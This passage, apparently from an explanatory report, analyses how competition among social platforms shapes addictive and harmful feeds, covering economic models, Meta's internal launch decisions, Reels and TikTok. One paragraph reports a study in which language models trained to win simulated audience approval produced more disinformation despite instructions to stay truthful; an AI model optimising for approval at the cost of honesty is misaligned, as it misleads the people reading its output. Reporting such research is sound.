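In the model so far, addictiveness costs the platforms nothing. In the example, they would therefore neither gain nor lose by giving it up together, so the game is not yet a full prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one when addictiveness has a cost, because the platforms would then save that cost by giving it up together.

Suppose the two platforms in the example can choose only zero or 0.168, and that the addictive version costs 0.03 to build and run. Each platform's profit is now its share of attention minus any cost. This two-level game and its cost are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

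| | Platform 2 restrained | Platform 2 addictive |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform 1 restrained** | 1 gets 0.500, 2 gets 0.500 | 1 gets 0.416, 2 gets 0.554 |
| **Platform 1 addictive** | 1 gets 0.554, 2 gets 0.416 | 1 gets 0.470, 2 gets 0.470 |

Each platform does better with the addictive version whether its rival is restrained (0.554 against 0.500) or addictive (0.470 against 0.416). Both therefore choose it and get 0.470, though each would have got 0.500 if both had held back. The structure is the same as in the example of the two shops that open on Sundays. The cost corresponds to the extra wages, and the time taken from a rival corresponds to the rival shop's lost trade.

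The addictive version brings a platform 0.084 more attention whatever its rival does. If building it costs more than zero but less than 0.084, the platforms face a prisoner's dilemma. At a higher cost, neither would build it, even without an agreement.

In the paper itself, platforms can choose any level of addictiveness, and the cost rises increasingly fast with that level. If the cost in the example were 2.5d², each platform would settle at 0.1, incur a cost of 0.025 and be left with 0.475. If the platforms acted together, they would choose zero and each keep 0.5.

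Proposition 5 shows more generally that once addictive features are costly enough, the user is better off if the platforms choose jointly than if they compete, however much time the user has. Platforms facing high costs stop well before users would leave, so they set their level of addictiveness by the extra attention that a bit more would bring. A platform acting alone counts all the attention it gains, including what it takes from others, while platforms acting together count only the increase in the total.

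According to the paper's Corollary 1, if the cost is above that threshold, each platform earns more under an enforced cap on all platforms, set at the level they would have chosen jointly, than it does under free competition. This formalises the claim that platforms are trapped, in the sense that they would all welcome a limit that none of them would adopt alone.

However, the platforms may benefit only from a mild limit. The joint level is zero in the example only because the user's total time never changes. If addictiveness also makes people spend more time on platforms overall, the best level for the companies together is above zero, and a stricter limit could reduce their profits. In the table, joint restraint saves each platform 0.03 in costs, so a fall of more than 6% in total attention would outweigh that saving. In the payment experiment, most of the time that people gave up did not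 go to the large rival apps, so a joint change strong enough to shorten use noticeably could well cost the industry more than it saved.

How much money a limit on addictive features would save companies is also unknown, and the paper does not measure it. Large neural networks for ranking are expensive to train and run, but infinite scroll costs little. A limit would save only the cost of running a feature and developing it further, not the money already spent on it.

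Ichihashi and Kim suggest that platforms might regulate themselves, for example by letting users hide "likes" or stop infinite scrolling. Such options are weaker than the limit in their corollary, which binds every platform. When Meta let users choose whether to hide like counts, few did.

### What the result needs

The result depends first on multi-homing, the use of several platforms at once. If the user could join only one, every platform would set addictiveness to zero. In the example, suppose both platforms set addictiveness at 0.168 and the user has to pick one. A platform that drops to 0.15 becomes slightly better for the user and gets all of their attention instead of half. The rival then has to go lower still, and this continues until both reach zero. Competition for members therefore improves the services, but when users can join both platforms, the competition is for existing members'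 time and makes the services worse.

Real users mostly resemble the multi-homing case. People who cut back on Instagram in the payment experiment already had YouTube, TikTok and Facebook on their phones. Ichihashi and Kim also count video streaming, mobile apps and online games as services that share a user's time, so someone who uses only one social network can still be multi-homing in their sense.

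Whether attention is scarce is harder to judge. The model can apply even though nobody literally runs out of hours for Instagram. The paper also interprets the limit A as a measure of how far addictive features can lengthen a person's total use. Attention is scarce in the relevant sense if those features soon stop adding to the total and only move time between platforms. When platforms also bear a cost for adding the features, the result still holds with a softer limit, beyond which more time becomes very unpleasant for the user rather than impossible.

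The worked example assumes an extreme form of scarcity, in which every minute one platform loses goes to the other. The diversion ratios in the payment experiment were far lower, so the example exaggerates how much of a reforming platform's lost attention goes to its rivals. The low ratios also suggest that a company would have some reason to keep its feed addictive even if it had no competitors.

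The remaining condition is that addictiveness, as defined in the model, lowers the quality of the service. Many features that increase use also make a service better, such as a search tool that finds what people want or a ranking that shows them posts they are glad to have seen. Ichihashi and Kim solve a version of the model in which a costly feature raises both the value of joining and the appeal of each minute spent on the platform. Competing platforms still want to take time from each other, but here that leads them to invest more in the feature than they would jointly, and the user is better off however scarce attention is.

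A real ranking system probably contains both kinds of feature. The system that puts a hostile quarrel at the top of the feed also finds a close friend's post among many others. A company that switches the whole system off loses attention for both reasons, and only part of that loss fits the model. The measured drop in attention under a chronological feed therefore may not show how much a platform would lose by giving up addictiveness alone. Removing only the features people would rather be without might reduce attention less, or at least bring users more benefit for each minute the platform lost.

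The model also assumes one user and identical platforms. It therefore leaves out differences in taste and network effects, which make a platform more useful as more people join it. The paper predicts that the main force will remain in richer settings. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this line of work to unequal platforms and to naive users, who ignore a feed's harm to them when choosing a platform. The original paper also finds that subscription fees and limits on use can lower addictiveness.

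### Attention as a common pasture

Ichihashi and Kim compare their result to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture. Each herder gets the full benefit of adding a cow, but all of them bear the damage to the grass, so together they put out more cows than the land can support. In the model, the user's attention is the pasture, and platforms take more of it by making their services more addictive. A platform that does this gains more of the user's time, while the other platforms bear most of the loss.

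Economists had made similar comparisons before. In *The Tragedy of Complexity*, Oehmke and Zawadowski model sellers whose products compete for a buyer's limited attention through their complexity. In their model, products that buyers understand well end up too complicated, and those they understand poorly end up too simple.

The comparison with a pasture fails at an important point because users, unlike grass, can refuse to join a platform, and that threat keeps addictiveness down. The difference matters most for single ownership, the usual remedy for overgrazing. A herder who owned the whole pasture would bear all the damage and so would stop overgrazing. But a company that owned every platform might raise addictiveness until using its platforms was barely better than using none, because users would have no rival service to turn to.

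The paper mentions that one platform could buy another to account for how each service draws attention from the other, as Meta can with Facebook and Instagram. When people's total time on the two services is nearly fixed, the merged company has less reason to make either of them addictive. When people have time to spare and addictive features are cheap, it has more reason to do so, and its users have fewer alternatives.

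## Whether more competition makes feeds worse or better

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition leads platforms to make their feeds addictive, at least when users have little time to spare. Many critics of the industry instead blame a lack of competition, arguing that dominant companies rank by engagement because their users have nowhere better to go. Breaking up a dominant company, or helping new ones to enter, should improve feeds if market power is the cause, but could make them worse if competition is.

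### The case for each side

In an article for the competition-policy site ProMarket, Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute argue that market power is to blame for engagement-optimised feeds. Network effects keep people on the dominant platform even if they would prefer the design of a smaller one, and its size also gives it more data for choosing posts and targeting ads. The dominant platform can therefore design its feed for advertisers, who want attention. If users had plenty of good alternatives, it would have to design its feed around what users want.

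TikTok is a difficult case for this argument because it was a newcomer that won a large share of people's time, and Instagram and YouTube responded with similar short-video feeds. Cooper and Arnao reply that these feeds still maximise predicted engagement, which benefits advertisers far more than users, and that the market is still hard to enter. But they also say that the dominant platforms' ad-funded rivals have the same incentives, which suggests that one more such rival would change little. Their argument therefore depends on a competitor that makes its money differently. The 2025 ruling that Meta has no monopoly also weakens their case, although users can lack good choices even in a market that no single company controls.

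Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein (2022), in *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, expect more competition to bring more variety, with some companies trying to attract users by being safer. These companies might publish measures of how addictive their service is, advertise to parents or seek good ratings from independent reviewers. Rosenquist and colleagues also warn courts not to treat extra minutes of use as proof that users have benefited, because people often use more of an addictive product when it is harming them.

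The same article contains the best argument that more competitors might not help, although Rosenquist and colleagues present it as a case for regulation. A company with a less addictive service would sell fewer ads, and its shareholders would press it to copy its rivals. If it charged a subscription instead, it would seem to be asking money for something others give away. Users also cannot measure what a feed does to them, so companies compete on how good it seems. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many users notice the harm and would leave because of it.

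### A model with two kinds of user

Banchio and colleagues model whether more competition makes feeds worse or better. An established platform (the incumbent) and a newer one (the entrant) each choose what share of their feed, h, is harmful, meaning that it keeps users on the platform for longer but leaves them worse off. Users see both choices and join one platform or neither. The incumbent has an advantage, such as more data, so if the two feeds were equally harmful, every user would prefer the incumbent. Both platforms earn more the longer their users stay.

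Rational users consider a feed's harm when choosing between feeds, while naive users ignore it and may even prefer the more harmful feed because it is more absorbing.

With the numbers from one of the paper's examples, the true value of joining each platform is

incumbent: 10 − 15h + h²

entrant: 3.25 − 18h + h²

and joining neither is worth 0. Each user of the incumbent spends 6 + 2h units of time there, so a completely harmful feed holds people for 8 units and a harmless one for 6. The units have no real-world meaning.

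An incumbent with no competitor can set h at 1, which gets 8 units from each naive user but drives rational users away. It can also set h at 0.70, where rational users are just willing to join, and get 7.4 units from everyone. The milder feed yields more in total once more than about 7.5% of users are rational.

When there is a competitor, the incumbent has to offer rational users more to keep them. The entrant could offer them a harmless feed worth 3.25. To match that, the incumbent would have to cut h to 0.46, which would leave it with 6.9 units per user. It will do this only if more than about 13.4% of users are rational. The results below are for three different shares of rational users.

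| Rational users | Harmful share with no competitor | Value to naive / rational users | Incumbent's harmful share with an entrant | Value to naive / rational users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | −4 / 0 | 1 | −4 / 0 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0 / 0 | 1 about 95% of the time, otherwise 0.60 to 0.70 | −3.8 / 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0 / 0 | 0.46 | 3.25 / 3.25 |

When 5% of users are rational, competition makes no difference to anyone's welfare. The incumbent serves only naive users, and the entrant takes the rational ones. Since rational users have no other tolerable platform, the entrant raises its share of harmful content to 0.18, where joining is worth no more to them than staying away. A better entrant would add more harmful content, leaving them no better off.

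When 20% of users are rational, competition helps everyone. The incumbent improves its feed to keep the rational users, and the naive users get the same feed.

In the middle row, competition makes the feed worse. An incumbent with no competitor would moderate its feed to keep the rational 10%. When an entrant is ready to take them, keeping them is usually not worthwhile, so the incumbent serves the naive majority instead. If it always did so, the entrant would stop trying to be the better choice, and the incumbent could easily win the rational users back. Each platform therefore has to vary its choice unpredictably, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

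### Why a better rival can make the main feed worse

A better entrant can also make the incumbent's feed worse. In another of the paper's examples, 10% of users are rational and the entrant starts out weak. At first, each improvement in the entrant forces the incumbent to cut its harmful share, h. By the time the entrant's harmless feed is worth 1.36, the incumbent has cut h to 0.60 and gets 7.2 units per user. It would get the same average by setting h at 1 and keeping only the naive 90% of users (0.9 × 8).

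If the entrant improves any further, the incumbent does better by letting the rational users go. Most of them leave, and the incumbent then has no reason to restrain its feed. The people who left are worse off too, because the incumbent is usually no longer a tolerable alternative and the entrant can add harmful content of its own. Banchio and colleagues prove that, for given preferences, users are better off on average when everyone joins the incumbent than when some join the entrant, however small the incumbent's advantage is.

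A feed can be completely harmless for everyone only if the incumbent has no advantage and enough users are rational. An incumbent with any advantage can always add a little harmful content without losing any users. Partly weakening a dominant platform can therefore do harm, even if removing its advantage entirely would help.

Awareness campaigns have a different drawback. Raising the rational share from 10% to 20% in the table makes everyone better off, but it also leaves the entrant with no users. If the entrant has running costs, it may close. The incumbent could then go back to a harmful share of 0.70, and its feed would be worth nothing to users again.

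A legal cap on harmful content can also strengthen the incumbent, while improving its feed by more than the law requires. With 10% rational users, a cap of 0.80 would be enough to make the incumbent reduce its harmful content to 0.46, because serving only naive users would no longer be worthwhile, and the entrant would again have no users.

Banchio and colleagues suggest that keeping minors off social media, as Australia has done for under-16s, could improve feeds for everyone else. If minors are more often naive, removing them raises the share of rational users among those who remain. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users are rational and a ban removes 300 naive ones. The rational share rises from 10% to 14.3%, above the 13.4% threshold, so the incumbent moderates its feed. But this works only if adults and minors were getting the same feed. A platform that can already tell them apart can choose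 a different share of harmful content for each group, and a ban would leave the adults' feed unchanged.

The same problem applies to personalised feeds in general. Naive users benefit from the presence of rational users only while the platform cannot tell the two apart. The better it can predict who will put up with a harmful feed, the less protection naive users get.

Nobody has measured what share of real users are rational in this sense, so the thresholds are only illustrations. An extension of the model lets users join both platforms, but only naive users ever do, whereas Ichihashi and Kim's users join several with full knowledge of the harm. Most real users have several apps, and it seems unlikely that all of them ignore the harm.

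### How data protects a dominant platform

A different model supports part of the argument about market power. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) model two platforms that learn what to recommend from their own users' reactions. Each platform picks a learning algorithm, then each user picks a platform and stays with it. How well a platform serves its users depends on its algorithm and on how many people supply it with data.

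Suppose an older platform with a million users gives each of them a benefit of 6. A newcomer with a better algorithm would give each user 9 if it had a million users, but it gives only 5 to someone who joins alone. The first user to move would therefore lose 1, even though everyone would gain 3 if they all moved together. The older platform is safe as long as it gives its current users at least as much as any rival could offer its first user.

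If there were only one user, competition would force the platforms to offer the best possible service. With many users, the market can settle anywhere between the best service a platform could offer a lone user and the best it could offer with everyone's data. The worst of these outcomes can arise when one platform enters first and attracts all the users.

Sharing data between the platforms removes this advantage, but it also leads both platforms to experiment too little. A platform learns by trying recommendations that may turn out badly for its users. If the data is shared, each user would rather join a platform that experiments less and learns from the other's users. In the examples that Jagadeesan and colleagues solve, users do better with shared data than in the worst outcome with separate data, but worse than in the best.

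This explains how a dominant platform can keep its users with a mediocre service, but not why it would use that freedom to maximise engagement, because platforms in the model try only to maximise their number of users. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that a platform with other sources of revenue, such as advertising, might settle on a lower quality. The model also assumes that users cannot switch or use both platforms. In practice, someone who tries a new app for a week gives it data without leaving the old one.

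### Competition among creators

Creators compete as well, for places in the feed. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, they can raise engagement through quality or through cheap tricks such as clickbait, and a user views a post only if it is worth at least as much as doing something else. One version of the model sets

value to user = quality − tricks ÷ tolerance + baseline

engagement = quality + tricks

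The baseline is a post's value when its creator makes no special effort, and tolerance is how well the user puts up with tricks.

Suppose tricks take creators no effort, and the baseline and tolerance are both 1. Under engagement ranking, creators keep adding tricks until the user is barely willing to look. A post with quality of 0.5 can carry tricks of 1.5, which reduces its value to the user to 0. If the platform recommended posts at random, creators would have no reason to add tricks or quality, and each post would be worth 1. Users are therefore worse off with engagement ranking than with random recommendations. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this also holds when tricks take effort, as long as they take less than quality does, all users tolerate tricks equally and the baseline is above zero. When users differ in tolerance, either system can be better for them. The Indian experiment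 with random posts could not test this, because it covered too few users to affect what creators made.

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform that ranks by engagement may fail to keep its users in the long run if it has competitors. If so, competition could improve feeds, since a company could gain by ranking differently. But their model contains only one platform, and they infer this conclusion from how little users get out of it. A (competing) company would also need users to recognise that its feed is better and creators to adapt to it. Creators who post the same videos everywhere may not change their style for one small platform.

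Language models could make tricks even easier to produce. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. Another language model, simulating readers, chose between pairs of posts and gave reasons. The researchers then trained the two models on the winning posts and the simulated readers' comments. After training, a version of Qwen won 57.5% of contests against the untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

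The effect was not consistent. A version of Llama trained the same way won 52.4% of its contests, but its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common with both models. El and Zou always had two writers competing, so their results show what can happen when a model learns to please an audience, but not whether more competitors would make posts worse.

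### What to look for in a real market

Researchers can check several of the assumptions that differ between these models. One is whether people choose between platforms or divide their time among them. This matters because in Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition improves services when platforms compete for members but makes them worse when platforms compete for members' time. The payment experiment suggests that users of Facebook and Instagram mostly divide their time.

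The effect of competition also depends on how many people leave for good when a feed becomes more harmful. Time spent on the app is a poor measure of this, because harmful content can increase it while driving some users away. A better test would be to change the feed for a random group of users and count how many had deleted the app a year later. Banchio and colleagues suspect that few Instagram and TikTok users would leave, partly because so many are young, and that more competition between the two might therefore not help.

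India's 2020 ban on TikTok offers another test. If rivalry pushes companies towards engagement, Instagram's feed in India should have become milder after the ban, compared with its feed elsewhere. If market power is to blame, it should have become worse. The usage figures from the ban can't settle this because they measure time spent on Instagram, not what people saw there. A company that uses one design worldwide might also not change it for a single country.

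X may be the clearest case to study. Banchio and colleagues suggest that users who were more sensitive to harmful content moved to Threads and Bluesky, while X catered more to those who stayed, but they give no data on this. Researchers could compare what the remaining users saw before and after the others left. An increase in harmful content would fit Banchio and colleagues' model, while a decrease would suggest that X had improved its feed to keep more people from leaving.

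## How pressure from rivals reaches ranking decisions inside a company

In economic models, a company considers its rivals when choosing how addictive or harmful to make its feed. In practice, ranking systems change through many small decisions, made by people who may not think about rivals. The way companies decide which changes to launch can still produce the feed that the models predict.

### How a change gets launched

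A team that wants to change the ranking, for example by demoting sensational posts, first runs an A/B test of the change for a week or two. The test shows how much the change raised or lowered measures such as sessions (the number of times people open the app), time spent, comments and reports of bad posts. If the measures that managers watch most closely hold steady or rise, the company usually launches the change for everyone. If they fall, the team drops the change or tries a weaker version.

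Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who disclosed a large set of internal papers in 2021, told a committee of British MPs and peers that the company runs many such experiments in parallel almost all the time (UK Parliament, *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

Every group in an A/B test has the same rival apps available, so the test measures the effect of a change while TikTok, YouTube and the others stay as they are. Each successful test moves the company closer to what game theory calls its best reply, the choice that serves it best given what the others are doing. If every company keeps making such changes, they stop only when none can gain by making another, which is a Nash equilibrium. Companies can reach it without predicting what rivals will do or wanting the result.

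In the two-platform example based on Ichihashi and Kim's model, the platforms share one unit of a user's attention, and a platform that becomes 0.01 more addictive takes 0.005 from the other. Suppose both start at zero addictiveness, with 0.5 of the attention each. The first company tests a 0.01 increase in addictiveness, sees its attention rise by 1%, and launches the change. The second company, now down to 0.495, tests the same increase, also sees a rise of about 1%, and gets back to 0.5.

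After 16 rounds, both companies have reached 0.16, just below the level at which the user would drop one of them. Each has run 16 successful tests whose gains add up to about 16%, but it still has half of the user's attention. The user's payoff has fallen from 0.787 to 0.576. If either company tested a step back, it would see a 1% loss.

In this example, the companies stop making their feeds more addictive because the user would otherwise leave. Real users may take months to leave, so companies that rely on two-week tests could go further than the model predicts.

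### Changes that pay off slowly

Short tests are biased against any change that lowers engagement at first but raises it later. Suppose a milder feed immediately cuts each user's time by 1%, but also reduces the share of users who quit each month from 2% to 1.8%. After two weeks, total time is about 0.9% lower than with the old feed. The milder feed catches up after about five months, and after two years it is 4% ahead.

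Fewer people would quit the milder feed from the first day, but a test can easily miss this benefit. With 10,000 people in each group, about 100 would quit the old feed in two weeks and about 90 would quit the milder one, a difference that could well be due to chance. The 1% fall in time spent is much easier to detect if the company tests enough people.

These numbers are invented, but YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's quality signals followed the same pattern. The results of a two-week test would have counted against both changes.

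Companies can correct for this with a holdout, a group of users who go without a feature for months or years after everyone else gets it. But a holdout only tests changes the company has already launched. If a change fails its first short test, the company usually does not run the longer test that might have shown it was worth keeping.

Haugen told the British committee that Facebook saw safety as a cost and not as a source of growth, which she called short-term thinking. She said the company's own research had found that people who had worse experiences on the site were less likely to stay. Monika Bickert (2021), Facebook's policy chief, gave a different account in written answers to US senators. She wrote that Facebook designs its goals and incentives to build the best app over the long term, and that safety is an important part of how it judges an app's health.

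### Safety changes at Facebook

In November 2020, Facebook engineers and data scientists posted the results of a series of experiments to an internal network. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described the experiments in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, an article for the *New York Times*, which had seen a summary. The company had asked users whether certain posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts.

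People saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team tried a second version, which demoted more posts but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

So the launch process allowed only as much of the safety change as Facebook could make without losing sessions. A company that treats every proposal this way will adopt all the improvements that do not reduce engagement and few of the others. The article does not give the size of the fall in sessions, so it is hard to say how much engagement Facebook was protecting.

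A Facebook spokesman told the *Times* that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Safety measures also failed for reasons other than engagement. People familiar with two other proposals said that policy executives had blocked one and restricted the other because they would mainly affect right-wing publishers or their readers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that.

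In an internal memo of April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, described a similar decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The memo is among the papers Haugen disclosed, and a newspaper article in the record of a House hearing quotes from it (U.S. Congress, 2021).

Stepanov's team had proposed removing a boost the ranking gave posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. She wrote that Zuckerberg did not think Facebook could do this broadly. He was open to a test, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", measured engagement based on responses such as comments and reshares. Nearly a year and a half later, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding a similar fix.

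The memo is good evidence because Stepanov wrote it for colleagues soon after the meeting. It shows that engagement could decide whether a safety change went ahead, although the word "material" suggests that Facebook might have accepted a small loss. Haugen went further, telling the British committee that many possible changes would each reduce growth by only half a percentage point or a point, and that Facebook would not accept even that. Bickert denied this kind of claim in October 2021, telling the Associated Press that Facebook had never put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2021).

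Meta tested hiding like counts on Facebook and Instagram posts. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper that draws on internal Meta documents, reports that hiding them reduced engagement and measures related to revenue, but also made likes less important to teenagers and had positive effects on their well-being. Meta launched the change only as an option. The Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that Meta seems to have picked a small measure like this to protect its commercial goals while appearing to deal with the problem.

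### Targets for time spent

Two trials in 2026 over harm to young users, in Los Angeles and New Mexico, revealed more about how Meta measures success. The lawyers suing Meta chose which internal documents to show from a very large collection, so the ones they showed may not be typical.

Jurors in Los Angeles saw "milestones" for Instagram in which average use rose from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that Zuckerberg disputed the lawyers' reading of these figures. A milestone could be a forecast rather than a target, though people may still feel pressure to meet a forecast.

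In a recorded deposition for the New Mexico case, Zuckerberg said that time spent had once been a major goal for Meta, but that the company had focused on other metrics since some time in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). This does not mean Meta stopped setting goals for engagement, because MSI also measures engagement.

*Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that most of the documents about time spent that were shown at the Los Angeles trial dated from 2017 or 2018. But in a 2022 performance review, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described his main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

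Zuckerberg also testified that time spent is one of the few measures a company can use to compare its progress with its competitors'. Meta cannot see the results of TikTok's own user satisfaction surveys, but it can estimate how long people spend on TikTok. If executives judge their position by time spent, they have a reason to be wary of any change that reduces it, so rivalry can affect ranking even when no team has a formal goal for time.

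Other evidence from the trial suggests that Meta can plan years ahead when it wants to. According to a 2018 presentation, people who joined Facebook at 11 were nearly four times as likely to keep using it long term as those who joined at 20. Zuckerberg said teenagers bring in less than 1% of revenue, so Meta's interest in them probably has more to do with the future. The bias of short tests may therefore affect routine ranking changes more than decisions at the top of the company.

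### How TikTok changed its rivals

Meta's response to TikTok is the best-documented case of a rival changing what a company shows its users. TikTok reached the United States in 2018 with a feed of short videos chosen by predicted interest, regardless of who posted them. Within a few years, users were spending so much time on TikTok instead of Facebook and Instagram that a document for Meta's board forecast a loss of $3 billion in advertising revenue. Meta added its own short videos, Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. In the FTC case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta had copied TikTok to keep its own users from leaving.

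Meta measured the effect of Reels on Instagram use by withholding the feature from a control group. People with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that he had never seen another feature increase time spent by close to that much.

Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the app, so the change reduced Meta's revenue in the short term. The company kept moving staff and money to Reels anyway. In an April 2022 email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), Zuckerberg said he agreed with shifting resources from other Facebook features to Reels.

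As Reels grew, friends' posts took up less of the feed. By January 2025, original posts from friends made up less than 15% of the posts people saw in Facebook's main feed, and 5% on Instagram. Over the previous two years, the share of time that Americans spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. The share spent on Reels had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

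YouTube added Shorts, which the court called virtually identical to Reels and TikTok's videos. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three were "deliberately" indistinguishable. The court's findings about motive concern Meta, so the similarity is only indirect evidence that YouTube was also responding to TikTok.

TikTok changed too. It began encouraging users to import their friends from Facebook and Instagram, and it has messaging and sharing features. Mosseri said the apps had "met in the middle". On all four platforms, people now spend most of their time watching videos that an algorithm recommends, and creators often post the same video to all of them.

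But competition was only one of six causes the court gave for the change in Meta's apps. Smartphones had spread, mobile data had become fast and cheap enough for video, and recommendation software had improved. Many people's friend lists were out of date. People had become less willing to post in public and were sending more private messages. An internal Instagram presentation concluded that the app was running out of friends' posts to show, and that its ranking was probably not why they had become rarer in the feed.

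Facebook also tried showing some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and time spent hardly changed in either group. This suggests Facebook could have kept somewhat more friends' content without losing engagement, if there had been enough of it. But replacing Reels with friends' content would have greatly reduced the time users spent on Facebook.

The court saw the shift as Meta giving its customers what they wanted. The extra time alone does not prove that. The lower rate of quitting is better evidence that people valued Reels, although strong habits could also have kept them from leaving.

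### Borderline posts and the competition with TikTok

In March 2026, the BBC reported claims that competition with TikTok had also led Meta to relax its limits on harmful material. The claims came from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, most of them from Meta or TikTok. Some of the claims are based on internal documents, and others only on what people remembered.

A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC called Tim, had worked on reducing "borderline" content, meaning posts that are harmful but legal, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said senior management told his team to allow more of it to compete with TikTok, and that a senior vice-president made the decision. Staff were told the reason was the falling share price, and Tim described colleagues looking for another 2% or 3% of revenue in the next quarter. If his account is accurate, managers knowingly accepted more harm,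 which is different from a feed drifting towards harmful posts through many small tests.

Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said that the company launched Reels without sufficient safeguards. In an internal study he gave the BBC, bullying and harassment were 75% more common in comments on Instagram Reels than in comments on main-feed posts, hate speech was 19% more common, and violence and incitement were 7% more common. The report does not give the underlying rates. Videos from strangers may also attract more hostile comments than friends' photos, so the figures do not show how much of the difference came from the rushed launch.

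Motyl also said that safety staff needed agreement from the teams running Reels to launch a protective feature. Those teams had a reason to refuse because hostile material gets more engagement. Another former senior employee said that Meta assigned 700 staff to expand Reels while refusing safety teams two child protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. These figures show where the company put its effort, but not how many people already worked on safety.

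Ruofan Ding worked as an engineer on TikTok's recommendation system from 2020 to 2024. He said the company tried to improve its algorithm almost every week to gain market share, and that he began to see more borderline posts appear after people had been watching for a while. The engineers treated each video as an ID number and relied on separate safety teams to remove harmful ones. A system like this can learn to promote such videos without anyone on the ranking team choosing to.

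Both companies rejected the BBC's report. Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and said it had strict policies and had invested heavily in safety. TikTok called the claims fabricated and said it invests in technology that stops people from seeing harmful content.

Later that month, their representatives told British MPs that safety was in their commercial interest. In the UK Parliament's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026), TikTok's Alistair Law called a safe environment "a commercial imperative". Meta's Rebecca Stimson said misinformation was bad for business because neither users nor advertisers want it. Facebook's "bad for the world" test is evidence against this, at least in the short term, because people opened the app less when it showed them less of what they had called bad. But session counts would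 not show whether advertisers were unhappy.

### Rivalry as an excuse

A company can also blame its rivals for decisions it would have made anyway. In October 2021, Facebook said it wanted regulation for the whole industry so that companies like it would not be making these decisions alone, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Facebook whistleblower says platform making online hate worse* (2021). A company might say this because competition kept it from changing alone or because it wanted to delay changing.

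The launch process can produce these decisions without rivals. An A/B test shows the same loss whether people spend the missing minutes on TikTok or sleeping. In the payment experiment, little of the time Facebook lost went to its large rivals. If people responded to the stronger "bad for the world" demotion in the same way, most of the loss would have occurred even without those rivals. A monopolist that watched sessions just as closely would probably have rejected the demotion too. The passages the press quoted from the Facebook summary and Stepanov's memo do not mention a competitor.

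Rivalry with TikTok helps explain Reels. Meta already wanted people's time before TikTok arrived, but it did not fill its apps with short videos from strangers until TikTok had shown how well they worked and begun to take Meta's users. Rivals can therefore change a company's feed by showing it what holds attention, as well as by threatening to take its users. Even if a rule later limited competition, Meta would still know how well these videos work.

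Tim's account would be even stronger evidence, because it describes one company changing its policy on the same kind of post as a rival grew. Meta sold ads before and after the change, so its general wish for revenue cannot explain it. But Tim is one anonymous source, and investors might have pressed for more revenue whatever had made the share price fall.

Rivalry therefore seems to matter more for large changes, such as the move to Reels, than for everyday decisions to reject changes that slightly reduce engagement. If so, Facebook might not have launched the stronger "bad for the world" demotion even with a promise that rivals would adopt it too. Facebook would still have lost most of those sessions, and only a rule requiring the demotion, or a different way of judging launches, would have changed the decision.

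## What happened to companies that gave up engagement on their own

Facebook rejected the stronger "bad for the world" demotion because it made people open the app less often. But platforms have made other changes on their own that reduced engagement. No large platform seems to have given up engagement ranking altogether, so the evidence comes from partial changes and from small services that never relied on it.

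The argument that a company can afford to act alone depends on whether users keep coming back. Total time on a platform is the number of users multiplied by the average time each spends there. A milder feed can reduce time per user without reducing the total, if it keeps enough users from leaving. This gets harder as the loss per user grows. A platform needs about 0.5% more users to make up for a 0.5% fall in time per user, but after a 21% fall, as happened with a chronological feed on Facebook, it needs 27% more (1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27).

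### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In 2011 YouTube's recommendation system was optimised for clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) describes the result, drawing on an interview with Cristos Goodrow, who ran the system. Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. They would then try several more videos, and the system counted every click as a success.

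On 15 March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching. Views fell by about 20% in a day, although just as many people visited the site. Some creators lost much of their advertising income, and one who had made misleading videos told Goodrow he would have to go back to work. The switch applied to everyone, so it changed what creators could earn from clickbait. The model by Immorlica and colleagues predicts this kind of effect.

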